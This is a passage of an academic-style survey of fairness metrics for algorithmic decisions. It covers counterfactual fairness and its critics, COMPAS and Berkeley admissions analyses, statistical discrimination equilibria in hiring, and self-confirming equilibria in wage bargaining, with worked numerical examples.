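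This shows how the method behaves if its model is right, which is all that Kusner and colleagues set out to show, but it is not evidence that the model is right. The choice of model also greatly affects individuals. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, repeated the study and compared the predictions for 40 randomly chosen Black men. The predictors' ranking of these men changed drastically between level 2 and level 3, so a school that admitted the top half would have admitted different people depending on which level's predictor it used. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes criteria that do not intervene on the attribute, and reports from the same data that these can also have different implications for which predictors to use.

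### Path-specific variants

Some effects of group membership may be acceptable. In 1973 the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) recounts how statisticians found no significant difference between the sexes when they looked at each department separately. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

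Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 75% of men and 25% of women apply to the easier department, the university admits 50% of men and 30% of women. The admissions process fails the basic version of counterfactual fairness because some women who applied to the harder department would have applied to the easier one if they had been men, and would have had a better chance of admission.

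Kusner and colleagues therefore offer a path-specific version. The analyst first decides which causal paths from A to the outcome are unfair. When A changes, features not on those paths keep their real values. If only the direct path from sex to admission is unfair, the test compares a woman who applied to the harder department with a man who applied to the same one. Both have a 20% chance, so the university passes.

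Someone has to decide which paths are fair, because this can't be determined from the data alone. Kusner and colleagues accept the path through department choice because they assume that applicants control that choice. But the statisticians who studied Berkeley attributed the pattern to biases in society, and anyone who thinks that schools steer girls away from certain subjects could reasonably call the same path unfair.

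### One person changes and everyone else stays the same

All these versions detect discrimination only as an effect of the attribute on the decision about one person. The analyst changes A for that person and recomputes their features and decision. The equations stay fixed, and therefore so do everyone else's beliefs and strategies.

In a labour market, though, the equations partly describe how other people behave. Suppose members of group b train less for a job because they expect rejection. An analyst can represent this with an arrow from A to training. The counterfactual for one applicant from group b is then a person with group a's expectations and training, in a market where the rest of group b still expects rejection and firms hire as before. The calculation shows that group membership affected this applicant's chances, but not what keeps the expectations in place or whether group b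 would train as much as group a if firms changed their hiring rule. An analyst who leaves out the arrow, perhaps because the groups have equal ability, will miss the effect.

A graph without loops also can't easily represent two parties who respond to each other, unless the analyst splits the process into rounds. The same problem arises when a wage depends on what other firms would offer.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only what changing a particular decision can influence. If banks lend fairly to women but customers avoid businesses owned by women, those businesses will still do worse. They suggest that causal models could help estimate how fair lending might change such behaviour in the long run, but they do not build one. Silva adds that the original criterion deliberately leaves out predictions that use information about several people at once. College admissions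 have to go beyond that criterion, because places are limited and one applicant's offer affects another's chances.

### Whether race can be switched

The second step of the calculation assumes that it makes sense to change a person's race while keeping their background factors the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects measuring a "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people. Most earlier critics had objected that nobody can manipulate a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann goes further and argues that discrimination is a thick ethical concept, which both describes and evaluates an act, as "cruel" does. On this view, a causal fact can never establish discrimination without an account of the social practices that make up a racial category and a moral theory of how to treat people given those practices.

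The philosopher Lily Hu raises a related problem with a test that Pearl quotes from a US court, in a 2019 piece for the online magazine Phenomenal World. The test is whether the employer would have treated someone of another race the same way if everything else about the case were the same. Jessica, in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, a post on a statistics blog, quotes Hu's example of Jamal, a Black student with a GPA of 3.7 at a predominantly Black high school. Jamal's white counterpart, Greg, might attend the same school and also have a 3.7. Or he might have a 3.9, adjusting for the average gap between Black and white students at that school. Or he might attend a mostly white school nearby and have a 3.82, adjusting for the national gap. An employer might treat Jamal the same as one of these Gregs but differently from another.

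Path-specific methods do not remove the problem. In a second article for Phenomenal World (2019), Hu points out that these methods keep only the effects along paths that somebody has deemed fair. Experts would have to agree on those paths and on the population used to estimate the gap in grades.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For example, randomizing the names on job applications changes the race that employers perceive. Kusner and colleagues also think it is counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, and Silva dismisses the argument from the complexity of race as a zombie that keeps coming back. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe the focus on perceived race as the predominant view in causal inference. They question the common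 assumption that the effect of perceived race is the same as disparate treatment.

The reply about perception works fairly well for an employer who sees only a name on a CV. It works less well for counterfactual fairness, which also has to change whatever race affected earlier in life, such as schooling and grades. Each version of Greg comes from a different causal model or a different choice of which causal paths count as fair, so the test has no definite answer until somebody chooses the model and the fair paths.

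### What the data cannot settle

Even when everyone agrees on what it means to change the attribute, the data may not show what would have happened if it were changed. Suppose half of each group passes a hiring test. In one model, every applicant would have had the same result as a member of the other group, while in a second model every applicant would have had the opposite result. Both models predict the same data, even in an ideal experiment that assigned people to groups at random. Yet a firm that hires everyone who passes is counterfactually fair to all applicants under the first model and to none under the second. The second model is far-fetched, but a milder version is plausible if some questions suit one group's background and some suit the other's.

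Kusner and colleagues accept that experiments cannot rule out such alternatives. They recommend treating causal models as provisional and mention a method that requires approximate fairness under several competing models at once.

Another option is to calculate a range for the counterfactual effect. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does this by starting from a causal graph and repeatedly sampling hidden factors and equations that fit both the graph and the data. The paper applies the method to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, and counts scores above 5 out of 10 as high. African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than other defendants to have a high score.

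To obtain the graph, they used an algorithm that infers possible arrows from patterns in the data, then ruled out some arrows using background knowledge. In the final graph, no path of arrows led from race to the score, either directly or through criminal history, so COMPAS automatically satisfied counterfactual fairness for race. The method estimated the gap at between 23 and 28 points and attributed all of it to "spurious" paths, meaning hidden factors linked both to race and to the score or the criminal record. Where someone lives might be one such factor. Rho and colleagues argue that such a gap should still count as unfair when nobody knows all the variables behind it.

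So the tool passed because the COMPAS graph lacked certain arrows. In the diagram Rho and colleagues use to introduce their method, race affects a defendant's criminal record because judges may be stricter with some races. If the COMPAS graph had included an arrow from race to criminal record, the tool would no longer have passed automatically.

The graph allowed sex to affect the score through criminal history, but the data left the size of that effect very uncertain. A woman with a misdemeanor charge and at most two prior offences would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score if she had been a man.

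Hidden factors complicate the Berkeley case too. If an applicant's technical skills, for example, influenced both the choice of department and the admission decision, comparing men and women within a department could be misleading. Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such factors and tested a set of inequalities that the data must satisfy if sex has no direct effect on admission. Data from the six largest departments satisfied them. But a model with a direct effect could have produced the same data, so they conclude that one cannot tell from the available data whether the admissions were fair.

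These analyses take the data at face value. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use, and found at least one of three problems in each. The label may be a poor proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know, the data may omit part of the population, or a firm's own policies may affect the outcome. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes people in that group more likely to default. Fawkes and colleagues calculated how far such problems could change the result of a fairness test, and found that realistic amounts of bias could make the range of possible results too wide to be informative. Demographic parity was the most robust metric and predictive parity the most fragile. They show how to express counterfactual fairness in the same framework, but their experiments covered the common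 statistical metrics.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter claim that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity, which is a statistical metric. If they are right, an auditor could test for counterfactual fairness without knowing any counterfactuals.

If a decision depends only on hidden factors that have the same distribution in every group, then the decisions also have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity. The firm with 200 applicants hired 50% of group a and 38% of group b, so it fails counterfactual fairness under any model where the hidden factors have the same distribution in every group, although it passes equalized odds.

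Rosenblatt and Witter applied this reasoning to the law-school data. They found no detectable difference in the level 2 predictions between groups defined by race and sex, but the level 3 predictions and the residuals used to make them did differ. Level 3 assumes that the residuals are independent of race and sex, so these differences are evidence against the level 3 model.

The other half of the argument is that a trivial change can make any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. The proof uses the predictor's own output as the hidden factor. This factor has the same distribution in each group, and a rule that outputs it unchanged gives the same answer for every value of A.

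Silva replies that calling a number a hidden factor does not make it a cause. Silva's counterexample is a firm that grades applicants by how many standard deviations they score above or below their own group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the grades have the same distribution in each, so demographic parity holds. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant from group b with a grade of 1 would also have had a grade of 1 in group a. But if the correlation between the scores a person would get in each group is 0.5, the expected grade in group a is only 0.5. No one can estimate this correlation from data, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

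The two papers partly address different questions. Rosenblatt and Witter say they start with only a predictor and may build whatever causal model they like. An auditor who wants to know how a real person would have fared does not have that freedom, so Silva's objection holds for auditing. Silva accepts the first half of the argument for the simplest models, and in those models auditors can use unequal selection rates to rule out counterfactual fairness. This check does not extend to path-specific variants, or to predictors that use features correlated with A but not caused by it.

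### When it coincides with other group metrics

Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that whether counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a particular group metric depends on why group and label are associated in the data.

| Source of the link between group and label | Example | Equivalent metric |
|---|---|---|
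| Group affects the recorded label but not the true one | Police are more likely to record crimes by one group | Demographic parity |
| Group and label both affect who is in the data | Illness and social class both affect who has laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
| Group and features both affect who is in the data | Finances and group both affect who applies to a certain bank | Calibration |

The equivalences hold under three conditions. Group membership and the true label must not affect each other. Nothing else in the model can cause group membership. No two causal effects can cancel exactly, because a system could then satisfy a group metric by coincidence.

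Anthis and Veitch checked the result on census data about income, to which they added an artificial sensitive attribute and each of the three biases in turn. They built a counterfactually fair predictor by averaging the predictions for the two values of the attribute. For each bias, the gap in the fairness metric that matches it was 0.004 or less, while the gaps in the other two metrics ranged from about 0.08 to 0.82. Equalized odds is therefore a good substitute for counterfactual fairness when the data has the second kind of bias, but can be a poor one otherwise.

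The first condition fails whenever group membership changes who becomes qualified. A firm whose decisions discourage group b from training can still satisfy equalized odds. But it fails counterfactual fairness if the model includes an arrow from group to training, because a person from group b would have been more likely to train, and so to get the job, if they had been in group a.

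## Identical groups that become unequal because of how they are judged

If employers expect little of a group and hire few of its members, training pays less for that group, fewer of its members train, and the low expectation becomes correct. This can happen even if the groups start out identical. It is a form of statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker without prejudice uses group membership to predict a trait they cannot see.

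### Phelps and Arrow

Economists proposed two versions of the theory in the early 1970s. In Edmund Phelps's version (1972), employers measure productivity less accurately for minority workers. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) gives an example of the effect. Half the men and half the women are qualified, but a test is less accurate for women. Of those who pass, 80% of the men are qualified but only 60% of the women. The firm loses twice as much on a bad hire as it gains on a good one, so it hires only people whose chance of being qualified is at least two-thirds. It therefore hires the men who pass and no women.

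Symmetric data rule out such a difference in measurement, but Kenneth Arrow showed that statistical discrimination can occur without it. He presented the theory at a 1971 Princeton conference, and Ashenfelter and Rees published the conference papers in *Discrimination in labor markets*. The main change from Phelps is that workers decide whether to become productive, and employers' beliefs affect that decision.

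In Arrow's model, employers pay minority workers less for the same work. Such unequal pay is illegal and fairly easy to detect, so *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) uses a model in which everyone in a job earns the same. Employers in this model may still be less willing to give one group the better jobs.

Each worker in the model has a cost of becoming qualified, and these costs have the same distribution in both groups. Workers first decide whether to become qualified. Employers then see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker is qualified, and choose a pass mark for each group. They set a higher pass mark for a group when they expect a smaller share of it to be qualified. In equilibrium, the share of each group that employers expect to be qualified matches the share that becomes qualified given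 the pass marks.

### An example with two equilibria

Suppose a job pays 0.8 more than the alternative. In each group, 5% of people are qualified at no cost. Training costs for the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A test passes 90% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each group. The firm gains 1 from a good hire and loses 1 from a bad one, so it hires people who are more likely than not to be qualified.

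If the firm hires everyone who passes, training raises a person's chance of getting the job from 20% to 90%. That is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so everyone whose cost is below 0.56 trains. More generally,

share qualified = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

When qualified people pass at a rate of 0.9 and unqualified people at a rate of 0.2, 58% of the group is qualified. Of the people who pass, 86% are qualified, so the firm is right to hire them. Only 15% of those who fail are qualified, so the firm is right to reject them. Group a is in this equilibrium.

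If the firm instead expects only 5% of group b to be qualified, it expects only 19% of those who pass the test to be qualified, because the 20% of unqualified people who pass by luck far outnumber the qualified people who pass. So it hires nobody from group b. People in the group then gain nothing from training, and only the 5% who can become qualified at no cost do so. This matches the firm's expectation, so the situation is also an equilibrium.

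A firm that expects fewer than 18% of a group to be qualified will reject even those who pass. If half of group b were qualified but the firm believed that only 10% were, it would hire none of them. The next generation would then see no point in training, so the firm's false belief would become true.

The firm could still be wrong about why so few people in group b are qualified. It might conclude that people in group b lack ability, and since it never hires them, nothing that happens at the firm would contradict this.

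The firm would also do better in the other equilibrium. It earns about 440 from every 1,000 people in group a and nothing from group b. But Coate and Loury assume a large number of employers, none of which can change what a whole group expects. An employer that started hiring people from group b who pass the test would lose money on most of them and hardly affect how many people in the group trained.

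The first of two important objections to the theory is that it does not explain why anyone pays attention to group membership, which has no bearing on productivity at the start. Patty and Penn regard this as a weakness of models like Arrow's. History can provide the explanation. If prejudiced employers once refused to hire group b, leaving just 5% of its members qualified, later employers who care only about profit will keep rejecting the group.

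The second objection is that workers might be able to break the equilibrium. A trained person from group b could offer to pay the firm 1 if they turned out to be unqualified. The job is worth only 0.8 to an unqualified person, so they would lose 0.2 by making the same offer, and the firm could trust anyone who made it. This works in the example, but real applicants would need to have the money, and both sides would need a way to settle whether the applicant was qualified.

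### What the tests report

With 1,000 people in each group, an auditor who knew everyone's label would find the following:

| Quantity | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 582 | 50 |
| Hired | 607 | 0 |
| Selection rate | 61% | 0% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 86% | Undefined |

The firm fails equalized odds by a wide margin, so the metric can detect this disparity from symmetric data. The firm also fails demographic parity. It fails counterfactual fairness because 235 people in group b passed the test and would have been hired with the same result if they had been in group a. Even a path-specific version that counts only the direct effect of group membership would detect this.

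Equalized odds does not reveal the cause, however. In the example of the less accurate test, the true positive rates are 80% for men and 0% for women, and the false positive rates are 20% and 0%. An auditor would see almost the same pattern in group b's case, but the remedy for women is a better test, and group b's problem is not an inaccurate test. The base rates do distinguish the two cases, since men and women are equally qualified. But an auditor who saw the base rates of 58% and 5% in group b's case might well decide that the firm was only responding to a difference in skill.

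The firm could also defend itself by pointing out that it hires by the same standard for everybody, at least a 50% chance of being qualified. People in group b who pass the test have a 19% chance, so they don't meet it.

A more practical problem is that the auditor may not have the labels. If only the people the firm hires show whether they are qualified, there are no labels for group b, and its true positive rate is zero divided by zero. The true and false positive rates for group a are not much use either. Both are 100% however the firm chooses, because everyone with a label was hired. The firm has the same problem, since it can learn about group b only by hiring from it.

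*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) notes the same problem in policing. If the police never inspect anyone in a group, the false positive rate among inspected people is undefined for that group. The paper adds that fairness researchers have implicitly been studying rates among inspected people, because those are the rates they can compute from data.

An auditor could ask the firm to hire a few people from group b at random. This would supply the missing labels and show a true positive rate near zero under the firm's usual rule. It would also confirm that about 5% of the group are qualified, which the firm could cite in its favour. Demographic parity needs no labels and is the easiest of the tests to run in this example.

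### More accurate for the group it never rewards

If the auditor looked at overall accuracy instead, the firm would seem to treat group b better. It decides correctly for 95% of group b, by rejecting all 950 unqualified people, but for only 86% of group a.

*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) uses a similar example to show that accuracy is a poor guide to who benefits. Its algorithm never rewards members of one group, but rewards members of the other whenever a signal indicates they are qualified. The signal is equally reliable for both groups.

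Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time, the reward is worth 1, and the costs of training are those of the hiring example. In the group that can win the reward, training raises the chance of getting it from 10% to 90%, so 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 81% are qualified. In the other group, 5% are. The rates are then:

| Measure | Group that can win the reward | Group that never gets it |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 0% |
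| False negative rate (share of qualified people not rewarded) | 10% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 97% | Undefined |
| Negative predictive value (share of unrewarded people who are unqualified) | 68% | 95% |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 95% |

The false negative rates here differ from those in Patty and Penn's table. For the group that never gets the reward, they divide the number of false negatives by the size of the whole group, which would give 5% in this example. For the other group, they divide it by the number of qualified people, which gives 10%. The algorithm overlooks every qualified person in the group it never rewards, and equalized odds detects this. Comparing 5% with 10% would make it look as if the algorithm overlooks a smaller share of qualified people in that group than in the other.

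Patty and Penn also consider the extreme case in which nobody in the unrewarded group would become qualified without a reward. The algorithm then makes no mistakes about that group. Patty and Penn count the group's false negative rate as zero, but the rate is undefined when nobody is qualified. An auditor could compare only the false positive rates, which are 0% for this group and 10% for the other.

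Everyone in the unrewarded group would still be better off in the other group. For example, someone with a training cost of 0.3 would gain nothing in the unrewarded group, but in the other group they would train and gain 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average. Patty and Penn prove that if people's preferences do not depend on their group, error rates are equal across groups exactly when nobody wishes to be judged as a member of the other group.

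### Why equalized odds removes the unequal equilibrium

A regulator could require firms to satisfy equalized odds, as well as using it as a test. This would change people's incentives to train. The gain from training is the value of the job times the difference between the true and false positive rates, so if both rates are the same in both groups, the gain is too. If training costs are also the same, the same share of each group will train.

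This argument is the whole proof of a theorem in Komiyama and Shimao's *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (2018), which states that under equalized odds the groups are equally qualified in every equilibrium. They assume one firm, a job worth the same to members of both groups, and training costs spread evenly over the same range in both groups. They also assume that people with higher scores are more likely to be qualified, but not that scores are equally accurate for both groups.

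In the hiring example, a firm under this rule has to treat everyone who passes the test the same, regardless of group. In the first year it hires 235 people from group b, only 45 of them qualified, and loses 145 on them. It still makes about 440 on group a, so it prefers this to hiring nobody. The next generation of group b knows that the test affects who gets hired, and 58% of them train. After that the firm has no reason to treat the groups differently, even without the rule.

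The theorem guarantees that the groups end up equal, but not that they end up at the higher level. If group b made up more than about three-quarters of the applicants, the firm's losses on group b would exceed its profit on group a. The firm would then hire nobody, which also satisfies equalized odds but doesn't lose money. People in group a would stop training, and both groups would end up at 5%.

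Komiyama and Shimao also simulated the effects of several rules, using data on 2,028 white and 782 Black respondents from a US survey of people who were teenagers in 1997. They counted people as qualified if their grade-point average was at least 3.0. An imaginary company had to predict who was qualified from other information, such as school records and attitudes. Welfare here means the total gain to the company and the applicants.

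| Rule | Gap in share qualified | Welfare per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 points | $2,339 |
| Same pass mark for both groups | 8.8 points | $2,305 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8 points | $2,411 |
| Equalized odds | 0 points | $1,412 |

Equalized odds was the only rule that closed the gap, but it reduced welfare by 40%. As with the credit scores, the predictions were more accurate for white applicants, and equalized odds stopped the company from using the extra accuracy. With symmetric data, the predictions would be equally accurate for both groups, so equalized odds would not reduce welfare in this way. The simulation also takes people's response to incentives from the model, not from observations of how hard students worked after a hiring rule changed.

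### Weaker rules

Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, and Komiyama and Shimao remark, without giving a proof, that it can leave the groups unequal. This can happen when the test differs between groups. Suppose it passes 90% of qualified people in both groups, but 40% of unqualified people in group b and 20% in group a. A firm that hires everyone who passes satisfies equal opportunity. But training raises a person's chance of being hired by less in group b, so only 43% of that group become qualified, compared with 58% of group a. Equalized odds would force the firm to hire more unqualified people from group a, which would make the groups equal by lowering group a to 43% as well.

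With symmetric data, a firm that hires the highest scorers can't satisfy equal opportunity in this way. The groups have the same true positive rate only if they face the same cutoff score, and then they have the same false positive rate too. For the same reason, ignoring group membership is enough to remove the unequal equilibrium. Title VII already requires firms to do this by banning different cutoff scores.

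If the data are not symmetric, ignoring group membership can discourage one group from making an effort. In one of Komiyama and Shimao's examples, members of a small minority score 10 points higher than the majority whether or not they make an effort, while effort adds only 1 point. The firm sets its pass mark to suit the majority. Nearly everyone in the minority then passes regardless, so hardly any make the effort.

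Coate and Loury tested whether affirmative action would change employers' beliefs, modelling it as a requirement to give workers from each group the better job at the same rate, which is demographic parity. They found that this eliminates negative stereotypes in some circumstances. In others, which they consider equally plausible, employers still correctly believe that one group is less qualified, and the policy can even widen the difference in qualifications. An employer who expects little of a group has to lower the standard for it to comply, which Coate and Loury call patronizing the group. People in that group then have less reason to train, because they are likely to get the job anyway.

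Suppose the test in the hiring example never makes a mistake. Without a quota, the firm hires exactly the people who pass, and 81% of each group become qualified. Now suppose a quota requires the firm to hire the same percentage of each group. Group a has more members, and the firm expects only 24% of group b to be qualified. It hires 81% of group a, all of them qualified. To match this in group b, it hires all of the 24% who are qualified and three-quarters of those who are not. An unqualified person in group b now has a 75% chance of getting the job, so training raises that chance by only 25 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.2, so 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24% of the group become qualified, as the firm expected.

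The firm could also comply by hiring fewer people from both groups. But because group a is larger, the firm would lose more good hires than bad ones.

In this equilibrium, both groups have the same selection rate and a true positive rate of 100%, so demographic parity and equal opportunity hold. Only equalized odds is violated, because the false positive rate is 75% for group b and 0% for the other group. This gap suggests that the firm favours group b. In a sense it does, but this favourable treatment also keeps the group less qualified. Coate and Loury think rewarding workers directly for getting ahead would be more reliable than making employers promote them.

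### Fixing the rule in advance

The firm in the hiring example picks the most profitable people from its existing applicants. Jung and colleagues instead study a decision-maker who announces a rule first and cares about how people respond. In their example, a court wants as little crime as possible and sees an imperfect signal of each person's guilt. The signal is equally reliable for both groups, but the groups may differ in other ways, such as their chances of finding legal work.

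The more a crime raises a person's chance of being convicted, the less likely they are to commit it. This increase is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, where a positive is a conviction. The court can maximize it in each group separately by convicting whenever a guilty person would be more likely than an innocent one to produce the observed signal. This rule does not depend on the group, so both groups get the same error rates. A court that aims only to reduce crime therefore satisfies equalized odds.

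The court knows that crime is more common in one group, and using this fact would make its verdicts more accurate. But people can't change which group they belong to. If the court treated a group's higher crime rate as evidence against its members, it would convict more of the innocent ones, and members would have less reason to avoid crime.

The equivalent in hiring is an employer or regulator who wants as many people as possible to train. In the example, the best rule for that goal is to hire everyone who passes, whatever their group. A firm that wants to profit from its current applicants will be tempted to break a promise to follow this rule as long as only 5% of group b are qualified.

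The result also depends on signals being equally reliable in both groups. If the court could identify guilt perfectly in one group but not in the other, the best rule would make mistakes only about the second. Jung and colleagues show that equal incentives do not require equal error rates. Suppose a firm's true and false positive rates are 90% and 20% in group a, and 80% and 10% in group b. Training adds 70 percentage points to a person's chance of a positive decision in either group, and 58% of each group become qualified. The firm fails equalized odds even though it gives both groups the same incentive to train.

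### Equal error rates with unequal results

Komiyama and Shimao's theorem does not apply if the job is worth less to one group. If a firm hires everyone who passes the test but pays group b only half the premium, 0.4 instead of 0.8, training is worth 0.28 to group b. Only 32% of group b become qualified, although the error rates are the same for both groups.

The same can happen if the firm does not test everyone. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, but the firm can test only 1,500 of them, and it tests all of group a and half of group b. A person in group b then has half the chance of benefiting from training, so again 32% are qualified. The firm makes more money from testing people in group a, of whom 58% are qualified, so it has no reason to change. This is an equilibrium even though the groups started out identical. If an audit covered only the people who took the test, it would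 find true positive rates of 90% and false positive rates of 20% in both groups, and the firm would pass equalized odds. If it covered all applicants, it would find a true positive rate of only 45% in group b.

Jung and colleagues consider a similar choice, by police officers deciding whom to inspect. The gap tends to close in that case because officers who want successful inspections concentrate on the group with more crime, which deters crime in that group until the two groups' rates are equal, whereas a firm concentrates on the group with more qualified people, which encourages still more of that group to train.

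Training may also cost one group more. Hu and Chen's *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018) models two groups with the same distribution of ability but different reputations. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done good work, and a better reputation makes it cheaper for the next generation to invest in skills. Firms that hire based on investment alone treat people who have invested equally the same way, which Hu and Chen describe as locally fair. But the overall results can stay unequal forever, because the group with the worse reputation keeps facing higher costs.

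In the hiring example, suppose that training costs in group b range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. A firm that hires everyone who passes satisfies equalized odds, but only 32% of group b are qualified, and the firm hires 42% of group b compared with 61% of group a. An auditor who did not know where the costs came from would attribute the hiring gap to a difference in skill.

Hu and Chen propose a temporary quota. Workers first enter a temporary labour market, where firms must hire from each group in proportion to its size. They then move to a permanent market, where firms judge them by their records and may hire whomever they like. Hu and Chen prove that the groups' reputations converge, after which the quota makes no difference and can end. If firms want more skilled workers than they can find, so that wages stay at their maximum, some people end up better off than they would without the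 quota, and nobody ends up worse off.

This result differs from Coate and Loury's because the quotas apply at different points. Coate and Loury's quota covers the well-paid job itself, so people can get it without training. In Hu and Chen's model, workers still have to reach a certain level of investment to enter the temporary market, and then need a good record to keep getting skilled work. Hu and Chen's result also depends on why group b's costs are higher. If the reason were something a better reputation does not change, such as worse schools, the groups would diverge again once the quota ended.

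## Unequal wages from beliefs about outside options

In most of the hiring examples so far, one group ended up with fewer qualified people or fewer jobs. In Fish and Stark's model of wage bargaining, every candidate is equally skilled and can get the job, and only the wage depends on what people believe.

### The firm, the candidate and the market

As before, the firm gains 2 − w from a hire at wage w, and the candidate gains w − 1. Each loses 1 if there is no hire, because the firm needs to fill a post and the candidate needs a job. Wages can range from 0, where the candidate is no better off than without a job, to 3, where the firm is no better off than with the post empty.

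The firm makes a single offer, which the candidate accepts or refuses. If the candidate refuses, both take their outside options, and the wage the candidate finds elsewhere may differ from the wage the firm pays a replacement. Fish and Stark treat the market as a third player that always does the same thing, and do not model the other firms. The classifier is the firm's rule for choosing each candidate's offer, so it outputs a wage rather than a yes or no.

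### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

In a Nash equilibrium, players are right about what the others would do, even in situations that never arise. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced a weaker concept in 1993, the self-confirming equilibrium. Each player must do as well as possible given their beliefs, and those beliefs must be right about everything that happens but can be completely wrong about situations that never arise.

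Suppose the market would pay a candidate 1.5, but the candidate and the firm both believe it would pay only 1.1. The firm also believes that a replacement would cost it 1.5. It offers 1.1 and the candidate accepts, so the candidate gains 0.1 and the firm gains 0.9. Neither expects to do better by acting differently:

| Alternative | Expected result | Expected gain | Gain now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm offers 1.2 | The candidate accepts | 0.8 | 0.9 |
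| The firm offers 1.0 | The candidate refuses, and the firm pays a replacement 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The candidate refuses 1.1 | The market pays 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The expectation in the last row is false, because a candidate who refused would gain 0.5. But only a refusal would reveal this, and the candidate sees no reason to refuse. The outcome is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, since a candidate who knew the truth would refuse the offer.

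Fish and Stark's Proposition 3.1 generalizes the example. Suppose the firm estimates what the candidate could earn elsewhere. If the firm believes a replacement would cost at least that much, and the candidate's own estimate is no higher than the firm's, then it is a self-confirming equilibrium for the firm to offer its estimate and the candidate to accept. These conditions don't depend on what the market would really pay, so any rule for assigning wages between 0 and 3 is an equilibrium under some beliefs, including a rule that pays one group less. The proposition shows that such outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are or where the beliefs would come from.

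The equilibrium breaks down if the candidate is more optimistic than the firm. A candidate who expected 1.4 elsewhere would refuse 1.1, and both sides would then learn what the market pays. If only the firm knows that the market pays 1.5, and it also knows that this candidate will settle for 1.1, it can still offer 1.1, and the result is also a self-confirming equilibrium.

The same offer can also be harmless. Suppose the firm offers 1.1 when both sides know that the market would pay the candidate 1.5 and that a replacement would cost the firm 1.5. The candidate refuses and gains 0.5 elsewhere. The firm gains 0.5 from the replacement, the same as it would have gained by offering 1.5, so it has no reason to raise its offer. The firm's rule is the same as before, but the candidate gains 0.5 instead of 0.1. Fish and Stark conclude that no definition of fairness based only on the classifier can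 distinguish the two situations. An auditor could tell them apart by checking who accepted, but would still not know that the people who accepted 1.1 could have had 1.5.

### Whether workers make this mistake

There is good evidence that real workers misjudge their outside options. Jäger, Roth and colleagues, in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024), asked employed people in Germany how their pay would change if they had to move to their next-best employer, and compared the answers with administrative records of how pay changed for coworkers who had left involuntarily. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10% expected it to change by only about 1%. They seemed to assume that other employers paid roughly what their own did.

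As a result, workers at low-paying firms were too pessimistic about their outside options. Those at firms around the 24th percentile of pay underestimated them by about 10 percentage points. Workers at low-paying firms also underestimated how wages changed for colleagues who left, which suggests they had not learned from those colleagues' moves.

In a separate online experiment, Jäger and colleagues told some workers, chosen at random, what similar workers earned on average. These workers revised their estimates of their own outside options and their plans for job searches and wage negotiations. Raising the expected outside wage by 10 percentage points raised the probability of intending to quit by 2.6 percentage points. The experiment measured intentions at the end of a survey, not what workers later did. The comparisons are also between workers whose employers pay more or less, not between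 races or genders. The results support Fish and Stark's mechanism but do not show that it creates gaps between groups.

### When everyone gets the same low offer

Fish and Stark use an offer of 0, not 1.1, in their formal results about fairness metrics. They call an equilibrium "blatantly unfair" if someone gains nothing or loses, although another equilibrium would benefit both sides. A candidate who accepts 1.1 gains 0.1, so the example does not qualify. But the metrics give the same results for either offer, as long as everyone receives it.

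Suppose 100 people from each group apply, all are qualified, and the firm offers each of them 1.1. For a numerical decision, demographic parity requires offers to have the same distribution in both groups. Equalized odds requires this among people with the same label, and here everyone is labeled qualified. Fish and Stark also consider sufficiency, which is closely related to predictive parity: among people with the same offer, the same share of each group must be qualified. That share is 100% in both groups. The offers necessarily satisfy all three metrics because everyone has the same offer and the same label.

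Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares people instead of groups. It uses one measure of how much two people differ in ways relevant to the decision, and another of how much their decisions differ. The second number must never exceed the first:

M(g(x), g(y)) ≤ m(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, g(x) and g(y) are the decisions they receive, m is the distance between the people, and M is the distance between the decisions. If two candidates are 0.1 apart, their offers may differ by at most 0.1. Fish and Stark object that identical offers pass whatever m is, because the distance between them is zero. Most critics object instead that nobody knows how to choose m, a problem Fish and Stark allow may be solvable.

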